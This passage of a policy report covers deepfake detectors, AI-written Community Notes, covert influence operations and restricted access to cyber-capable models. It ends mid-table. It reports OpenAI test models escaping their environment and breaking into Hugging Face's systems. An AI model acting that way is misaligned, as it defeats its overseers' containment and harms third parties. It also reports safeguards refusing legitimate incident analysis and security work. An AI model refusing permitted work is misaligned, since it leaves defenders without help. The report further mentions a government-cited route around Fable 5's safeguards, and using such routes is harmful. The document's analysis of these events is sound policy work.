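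Coefficient Giving still provides most of SecureBio's funding for this work, so a change in the foundation's priorities could end much of the monitoring. Kaufman, who now leads the project, recalls in *Transcript* (2026) first reading about the idea in a list of proposals for reducing biological risk, co-written by the person who runs the foundation's biosecurity grants.

Governments have begun to contribute. The UK Health Security Agency has monitored English sewage for polio for four years and has spent the past year testing newer methods. It will expand the programme with £3 million from a government security fund, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026). Days after the US lost its status as free of continuous measles transmission, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts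 bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026).

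## Detecting disinformation

Biobot's rubella finding was correct, but nobody was in danger. Detecting disinformation, which is false material spread to deceive, presents a similar difficulty. Correctly identifying a picture as AI-made doesn't show that it deceives anyone, and people can also use genuine pictures to support a lie.

AI can help with three tasks: recognising AI-generated pictures, voices and text, judging whether a claim is true, and finding accounts that secretly work together. Suppose someone posts a real photograph of a 2015 flood and says it shows yesterday's storm. Even a perfect detector of AI images would not flag it. A fact-checker could expose the false date, but could not tell from the picture that the 200 accounts sharing it all belong to one office. That office might also spread true stories that suit its purpose, and only an investigation of the accounts would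 reveal that it was behind them.

### Tests on fakes that people had shared

A deepfake is a realistic picture, recording or video made or altered with AI. Developers train a detector on many real and fake examples, and it estimates how likely each new item is to be fake. Its accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new items resemble the training examples.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated in 2024. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Much of it came from people, many of them journalists, who had sent suspicious items to the free checking service TrueMedia.org. The researchers labelled each item by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation.

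Open-source detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Compared with the detectors' original tests, AUC fell by an average of 48% for audio and 45% for images. One audio detector dropped from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The paper's abstract reports a 50% fall for video, but the scores listed for the three video detectors fell by only about 41%.

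Commercial detectors did better. The best correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, since a second labeller disagreed with the first on fewer than 10% of items. However, two people can agree and both be wrong, and the analysts could look up where an item came from.

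The researchers also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The best retrained detectors reached 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio, so outdated training examples had caused much of the failure.

Video detectors still do badly on some newer fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI-generated crisis footage from nine sources. When set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the source, compared with the 5% they would have caught by flagging 5% of all videos at random.

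*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited still images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. One edited image, with two parked vehicles removed, was reportedly submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The study tested 24 detectors of three kinds.

| Kind of detector | Number tested | Average share of fakes caught | Average share of real photographs flagged |
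|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built image detectors | 10 | 28% | 12% |
| Language models adapted for detection | 6 | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose AI models | 8 | 52% | 6% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall result, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the real photographs. One purpose-built detector that had averaged 95% accuracy on eight older collections, with fakes and real photographs weighted equally, scored 61% on this one.

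General-purpose models have an advantage because they know about the world. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire supposedly shown. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right for a real fire. Checking a picture against past events works only if the model already knows what happened. Some models also recognised fakes that had circulated before. These advantages would probably shrink in the first hours of a new event, when nobody has the facts yet and a fake can do the most harm.

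Many people object that detectors become less accurate as image generators improve. A better detector does not stop anyone from building a new generator, so defenders have no obvious saturation point like the one in software. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) partly answers this objection. Its detector had an AUC of 0.96 across 33 generators and 0.93 on the 14 of them released after December 2024.

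A detector can therefore cope with some generators that are new to it, but it may still miss many of the pictures that people actually use to mislead. B-Free, the runner-up in that test, scored 0.89 on the same 14 generators, but another version of it caught only 36% of the fakes that Yu and colleagues had collected.

### Why most flags can be wrong

As with METAGENE-1 and rare viruses in sewage, even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if fakes were rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. It would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine pictures, so only about one in six flags would be correct.

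Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more fakes. At the rates Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved in Yu and colleagues' test, a detector would miss 40 of the 100 fakes, but 60 of its roughly 215 flags, or about 28%, would be correct. If the first detector caught every fake but still flagged 5% of genuine pictures, its share of correct flags would rise only from 16% to 17%.

The same detector is far more useful to a journalist who checks only suspicious pictures. If half of those are fake, 95% of the pictures the detector flags are fake.

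### Signed records and watermarks

A platform can look for a mark that shows where a picture came from, instead of searching for traces of AI. There are two main kinds of mark.

The C2PA standard, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or editing program attach a digitally signed record of how it made or changed a file. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A signed picture can still mislead, because a photographer can sign a picture of a staged event or give a real one a false caption.

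A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, changes pictures, sound or text in ways that people do not notice but matching software can recognise. Finding the mark is good evidence that a tool with SynthID produced or edited the content, but not that the content is false, because someone may have used AI only to sharpen a real photograph.

As with AI-designed proteins, a missing mark proves little. Many cameras and AI tools add none, and a file can lose its signed record when it moves between websites. Suppose half of 100 suspicious pictures are AI-made and 60% of those have a mark. Then 20 AI pictures and all 50 real ones are unmarked, so 29% of the unmarked pictures are AI-made. The true figure may be higher, because people who want to deceive are more likely to choose tools that add no mark.

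Marks are most useful to people who want others to believe them. If a news agency signs its photographs, readers can confirm that a picture came from the agency, which they cannot do with any detector.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act now makes some marking compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, companies must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Developers must also add machine-readable marks to generated text, sound, pictures and video. According to the law firm William Fry, developers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add these marks, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that a ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2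 December.

The law specifies what companies must do but leaves much of the method open. A code of practice offers practical steps but is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). By late August, Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

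Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that these rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies, such as foreign interference. A company with European customers has good reason to comply, but a foreign intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not, and the rules would most need to reach that service's material.

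### AI-written notes on X

Neither marks nor detectors can show whether a claim is true. Volunteers on the social network X try to do so through its Community Notes feature, by writing short corrections, usually with sources. Other volunteers rate each correction, and X shows it under the post only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

X works this out with a statistical model of the ratings, in which "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In its basic form, the model is:

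predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. Eighteen left-leaning raters call a note helpful and two right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The note has 90% approval, but political appeal explains all of it, so its score is 0. Ten raters from each side rate a second note, and eight on each side call it helpful. This note has 80% approval but a score of 0.3. The real system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

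Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to run AI systems that propose Community Notes for posts that users have questioned or asked for a note on. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the programme, explains that each AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. Its daily limit then depends on how people rate its notes. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

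X's own system, the Community Writer, first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Its language models research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that seem weak or badly sourced. After submitting the notes, the system tracks their early ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

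The number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. The AI writers seem to have added to human work rather than replaced it, because 42% of posts with a visible note had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. But few people control the AI writers. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. A mistake in one popular system could therefore affect many notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear.

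### Are the AI notes better, and are they faster?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether X shows AI-written notes more often than human ones. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined every note from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and found that X showed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of human notes on the same posts.

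The difference comes largely from what each study compared. R Street's AI and human notes were mostly about different posts, and AI writers receive posts that people have already questioned. In about 18% of the human notes, the writer said the post was not misleading, and X never shows such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.8%. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but their AI notes were often posted after the human ones and so received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

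Li and Bakker studied individual ratings of AI and human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. When they criticised a note, they said it was unnecessary 37% of the time for AI notes and 26% of the time for human notes. They often said this of AI notes because the AI had taken a joke literally.

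None of these figures measures accuracy, since a note can be popular on both sides and still be wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. The closest evidence on AI notes comes from Li and Bakker, whose critical raters called them incorrect about as often as human notes (24% and 23%). A better test would have experts check a random sample of both kinds without knowing which were written by AI.

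AI has sped up the writing of notes more than the whole process. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But half of the posts were more than three hours old when they reached the fastest of X's lists for AI writers. R Street found that a decision then took a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, because both have to wait for volunteers. Most notes never get a final decision.

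X has also tried having an AI draft a note and revise it in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes, but that X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone. Too few people took part, much as curl had too few people to check its flaw reports.

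### How much a note reduces sharing

Delays in adding notes matter because false posts spread quickly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from 2023, before AI note writers existed. It compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. A note cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because most reposts came before the note.

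The overall reduction in reposts (11.6%) was about a quarter of the reduction after the note appeared (46.1%), which means that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened by then. If notes appeared when half the reposts were still to come, and worked equally well, they would cut the total by about 23%. Notes reduced views by less, 13.5% after the note appeared and 5.5% overall.

Most doubtful posts never get a visible note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 29,294 posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Only 3.3% displayed a note, and these received 5.3% of the likes. If about half of the likes went to false posts, and every note was on a false post, notes covered about 11% of the false material by popularity. Cutting reposts of the noted posts by 11.6% would then reduce the total spread of false material by a little over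 1%. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different years and uses likes as a proxy for reposts, but it suggests that wider and faster coverage would matter more than better wording.

### Finding accounts that work together

A covert influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Social media companies look for accounts that behave alike, for example by posting the same links at the same times. AI developers have another source of evidence, because they can see what the operators ask their models to do.

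OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described four covert influence operations and noted that people who misuse AI typically combine it with other tools. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence that the work was large and well funded.

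OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that in June the company banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to support an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many social media accounts automatically. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on accounts that had promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

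Proving that two operations are connected is harder. In a group of accounts it calls "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI found a cartoon showing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. An account from an earlier operation had shared a video on the same theme. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection, and ordinary users with the same opinions might well share similar material.

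OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. It placed the Tech and Tariffs operation in the lowest category because the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond its original audience. The scale measures how far material travels, so even a high category would not prove that people believed what they saw.

The low category may mean that such operations are ineffective, that OpenAI stops them early, or that it mainly catches the careless ones. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that total includes scams and hacking as well as influence operations. Developers also cannot observe people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

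In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect greater danger from swarms of AI agents that cooperate, imitate how real communities behave and adjust to people's reactions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such a swarm from a set of invented identities that people control. The agents in a swarm keep their identities over time, share information, learn from the response and act partly on their own.

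The operations OpenAI describes seem closer to the older kind, in which human operators use AI to write posts and automate routine tasks, so they are weak evidence about swarms in either direction. Schroeder and colleagues warn about swarms but do not measure their effect, which they write is "not predetermined". A useful test would place simulated swarms among realistic accounts on a closed copy of a social network, then count how many swarms investigators find and how many real groups they accuse by mistake, since football fans and political party members also post together.

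### Doubting what is true

Warnings about fakes can make people doubt genuine material, and a politician can dismiss a real recording as AI-made. Doubt about true claims is common. Of the posts that users questioned and Grok gave a clear verdict on, it judged 51.4% to be true. Grok can be wrong, but in a sample, another AI model agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts the second model could not judge. Only about 5% of the questions were about whether a picture or video was real, so this is stronger evidence of doubt about claims than of doubt about recordings.

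Community Notes does little to ease such doubts. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's collection, but X's rules kept all of them hidden. X says it plans to let such notes earn the rating needed to appear. Wack and Warren also cite experiments in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. If AI labels have the same effect, people may trust unlabelled AI pictures more, which is another reason to explain that a missing mark proves little.

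The best defense against fake recordings is evidence that genuine ones are authentic. A signed record can show that a photograph came from a particular camera and has not changed since. A witness's old phone may not create this record, in which case a journalist will still have to find the original file or other footage of the same event.

### Lawful speech

Moderation can also silence people who have done nothing illegal, since false statements, satire and anonymous political opinions are often lawful. Community Notes partly addresses this objection by leaving the post in place and requiring people with different views to agree on a note. Fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok rated true displayed a note calling them misleading. A note still reduces a post's audience, and Miller and colleagues cite research in which a note doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

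EU rules mostly require labeling content rather than removing it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, public-interest text needs no label if a person has reviewed it properly and taken editorial control, but a quick glance is not enough. Creative works also face lighter requirements, but the Commission interprets that category narrowly, so satire that mixes jokes with real news may need a label.

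Automatic removal carries the greatest risk. With the detector in the earlier example, a platform that deleted every flagged picture would delete about five genuine pictures for each AI-made one, and some of the AI-made ones would be harmless. Human reviewers could check the flagged pictures instead, but the platform would need enough reviewers, and Community Notes already has too few.

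## Who should get the strongest models first

Some AI developers now restrict who can use their strongest cybersecurity models. X similarly restricts AI note writers, which must pass a test before they can propose notes and may propose more if people rate their notes well. Anthropic began by choosing its users, while OpenAI lets defenders apply and checks who they are. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download.

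### Three ways to release a model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) coined the term "differential access" in May 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* gives developers three options. They can "promote access" to low-risk models by releasing them openly or encouraging defenders to adopt them. They can "manage access" to riskier models by selecting who may use them and helping those users adopt them. "Deny by default", which IAPS reserves for the most dangerous capabilities, limits the model to a few chosen defenders. IAPS advises developers to choose based on how capable the model is and on each defender's role and maturity, meaning roughly how well its staff could use and protect the model.

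Anthropic began with fairly strict limits on access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic argued that the model's cybersecurity skills would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety, and that defenders needed to start first. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including water, power and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

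A week later Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public. It passes some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. From August, business customers could scan their own code with the restricted Mythos 5 but could not give it instructions. Anthropic reasoned that a malicious user can steer a model they talk to directly, but can do much less with a list of suggested patches.

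OpenAI has admitted more users from the start. It began a programme in February, and in April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, offering the most thoroughly vetted of them a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, because the company does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". By September the programme, now called Daybreak, had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

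Anthropic also adopted tiers in October and is moving the original Glasswing members into the highest one. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's September announcement.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Decision within about two days |
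| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | 75 users; about two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | Common defensive work with OpenAI's main models | Approval by OpenAI |
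| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Sensitive work with specialised models | Approval by OpenAI |
| Open-weight models | Anyone | Anything the model can do | None the developer can enforce |

The companies' totals are hard to compare because Anthropic's 200 or so organisations had its strongest model, while OpenAI's 2,000 include users of the less specialised tier. Both totals are small compared with the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of them by June and OpenAI's programme had reached 1% by September.

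People who download an open-weight model can adapt it to their needs and collaborate on it more easily, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). They can also remove any safeguards it has. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

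### The defender's window

Greg Brockman and OpenAI call the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use AI to fix their systems before attackers have equally good tools. In August, OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations called for collective action to use this window. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, though Brockman says competitors' tools would also work, as long as defenders get something capable now.

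When defenders have little time, a developer could respond by giving the model to everybody at once, so urgency alone does not justify restricting it. The argument for differential access also depends on four claims: that the selected defenders are ahead of attackers, that they can fix enough in the time they have, that nobody else obtains the model, and that the benefit exceeds the harm to everyone left out.

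### How long the lead lasts

An AI company's lead over its rivals lasts weeks. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to it on cyber tests. But OpenAI's safeguards limited what the public could do with GPT-5.5, so defenders' lead over attackers lasted longer.

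The best measure of that lead is how far open-weight models trail. In July, AISI measured the lag at four to seven months. At that lag, attackers could first have downloaded an equivalent of Mythos Preview sometime between early August and early November. The launch partners would have had a lead of 17 to 31 weeks from 7 April, plus a few more weeks for those already using the model. Organisations that joined on 2 June would have had 9 to 23 weeks, and customers who could first scan their code on 21 August would have had at most 11 weeks and possibly none.

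These dates could be too early or too late. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's may take longer to repeat. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. A foreign government could also get such a model sooner by stealing one or training its own.

The lead was real, but it was shortest for the organisations that joined last. It may also have protected them less than its length suggests, because the NCSC found in November that attackers were still succeeding by exploiting old, known weaknesses.

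### Whether defenders can use the time

Large software firms were able to act on the flaws that the strongest models detected. Mosk found that firms with early access to those models published about twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have. Open-source maintainers mostly could not keep up, and by November they had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if people use the time to make and distribute a vaccine. China kept COVID-19 out for two years, but many of its elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a deadly wave followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the IAPS report, think that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

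Before a hospital connects a new model to its network, for example, somebody has to adapt the model to the hospital's equipment, test it where a mistake cannot hurt a patient, and teach the staff when to overrule it. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on this kind of work. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital to test tools that find and patch flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for water utilities, ports and power grids. They also want engineers to work alongside the operators' staff.

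Price is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Anthropic's April price, once the free credits ran out, was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A scan with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750. Weekly scans would cost $195,000 a year, compared with $7,800 for a model at a twenty-fifth of the price. A small utility may therefore benefit more from being allowed to use a cheaper model freely than from occasional access to the best one.

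Both companies now try to reach such organisations through their suppliers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security and consulting firms, including IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare, that use its restricted models on their customers' behalf. The customer gets the findings and some expert help, and the supplier keeps control of the model. This should reach organisations that would never apply for access themselves, provided they can pay the supplier.

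### Whether the model stays in trusted hands

Every organisation that joins makes a leak more likely, as with the embargo on the PHP fix. If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in during the head start, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000.

A stolen copy of a model matters more than a stolen account, because a developer can close the account within minutes of noticing the theft but nobody can recall the copy. Anthropic requires applicants for its higher tiers to control the devices their staff use and to run background checks, but it largely takes their word that they do. It also keeps records of most users' activity to look for misuse. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models for customers who want no records kept.

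People can also get past the safeguards on a public model. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have known more than they told the company. Anthropic concedes that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for any developer at present. By August it was offering Mythos 5 again.

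The developer's own laboratory is also a weak point. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No list of approved users could have prevented this, because no customer was involved. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI has since imposed stricter controls on its research systems and accepts that they slow its research (OpenAI, 2026).

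This claim has the weakest support of the four. The access programmes control who may instruct a model, and they seem to do so reasonably well, but a model can cause harm before any of their rules apply.

### The cost to those left out

Excluding defenders from the strongest models can hinder their response to an attack, as happened at Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because records of an attack look much like an attempt to carry one out. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were.

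OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme afterwards. Hugging Face had an open-weight model to fall back on and staff who could run it, which a school or a small hospital would probably not have. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have their own model ready before an emergency, though it does not oppose safeguards on commercial models. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of investigation. Even its two-day target for a decision is a long wait during an intrusion, so defenders need to apply in advance.

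Many organisations outside the programmes still benefit from them. A shop that uses Windows gets Microsoft's patches without using Mythos itself. But those patches don't help if the shop's weak point is an old, custom-made payment program.

A security firm denied access to a model may also lose customers to a competitor that has it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It describes selective access as a way for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn money from dangerous skills while keeping them from attackers. Because few outsiders can test a restricted model, most have to take many of the developer's claims on trust.

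The companies also differ on whom to trust. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, such as the risk that a government could force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI's approved users include defence and law enforcement organisations. A police contractor might therefore get a strong model from one company and not the other, based on criteria that no legislature has debated.

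For widely used software, the benefit of a short head start probably outweighs these drawbacks, because a patch from one company can protect millions of people who have no access to the model. This argument weakens once an open-weight model catches up, because attackers can then get the capability anyway, while the restriction still keeps it from honest people who cannot run such a model themselves.

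### The case for wider access

R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the best tools, and that attackers carry on whatever American developers decide. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew the same lesson from the July incident and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on who receives the defensive benefits. AI could improve defense more than attack overall and still leave small organisations worse off, because an attacker can reuse a method on many weak targets while each defender has to make the tools work in its own messy systems.

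That last point also weakens the proposal, because if small defenders lack the staff to adapt a tool, opening the model to everyone does little to help them, while attackers who have those skills benefit at once. Small defenders gain more from wide access to finished products, such as a scanner that suggests fixes for code they own. Releasing the model itself widely would mainly help skilled people outside large institutions, such as independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in other people's software. Both companies' programmes now admit these researchers at the lower tiers.

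### The case for narrower access

People who favor narrower access can cite Anthropic, which wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level skills to the public. Safeguards have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Fable 5, released a week later, had strong but imprecise safeguards, and Anthropic told Axios that the model would refuse some legitimate security work.

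If nobody can build a safeguard that does both, a developer has to choose its users instead. This is a good reason to limit the most permissive models, such as those that develop exploits, to a few well-protected teams. The case for restricting models that open-weight developers have already matched is weaker, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and get its help. Narrow access also depends on the selected teams using it well, and they already had the best security staff.

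### The case for slowing down

A more radical objection is that defenders cannot win a race to patch, so developers should build stronger models more slowly. In the simple model of attackers and defenders described earlier, better tools always help attackers if defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. The number of people who maintain open-source software is not growing that fast.

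Slower development would also address the risk that the July incident exposed, which no rule about releases can do. It might delay attackers' models too. Some developers train cheaper models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and they would have less to copy if the strongest models improved more slowly.

The main difficulty with slowing down is that several companies and governments would have to agree to it and be able to check on each other. If one company slows down alone, its rivals reach the same capability anyway, perhaps with less interest in warning defenders. Some of the software evidence is also more hopeful than the 12% figure, because paid teams such as Mozilla's fixed flaws at many times their usual rate. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest for volunteer-run software and old industrial equipment, where more time would allow repairs that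 smarter models cannot speed up.

### Should governments choose?

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that governments should help choose which defenders get the strongest models first, partly because developers know their models but not the classified evidence about who is attacking whom. They also note that the US government owns custom software, which no Glasswing partner can repair. They want officials to negotiate access for federal agencies and infrastructure operators, and to fund tools that recommend other protections when a hospital or utility cannot install a patch.

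By Anthropic's account, the government issued the June order on verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and defenders around the world lost both models the same evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in Washington's use of export controls on AI. A foreign hospital that depends on an American model now has to consider that it could lose access without notice. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

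The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects of this kind. Whoever decides, applicants should be able to read the criteria, learn why they were rejected and appeal to someone else. IBBIS already gives people who request its sensitive DNA screening data reasons for its decisions and a chance to respond. Anthropic publishes general criteria and lets applicants reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new application.

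### Rules for deciding who comes first

A developer can give one organisation access without taking it from another. The order of admission matters only because the developer has limited staff to vet applicants, limited computing power, and a limit on how much leak risk it will accept.

Anthropic's June estimate suggests prioritizing systems by how many people depend on them. This favors widely shared software, where one patch does the most good, but it treats a broken web browser as seriously as a failed water supply that affects the same number of people. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how badly people need a service and how long it would take to restore. Well-protected parts of a power grid may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. A strict threshold of 100 million people would exclude every town's waterworks, though a company that makes waterworks controllers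 might qualify.

A second approach is to ask whether the owner can fix what the model finds, as Anthropic does for its open-source scanner. This avoids sending volunteers more findings than they can handle, but it favours the organisations that need the least help.

The time until attackers have the same model affects both rules, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each system's score is the number of people who depend on it, multiplied by the share of its flaws that the owner removes in that time.

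| Owner | People who depend on it | Speed of repair | Score if attackers need 2 months | Score if attackers need 6 months |
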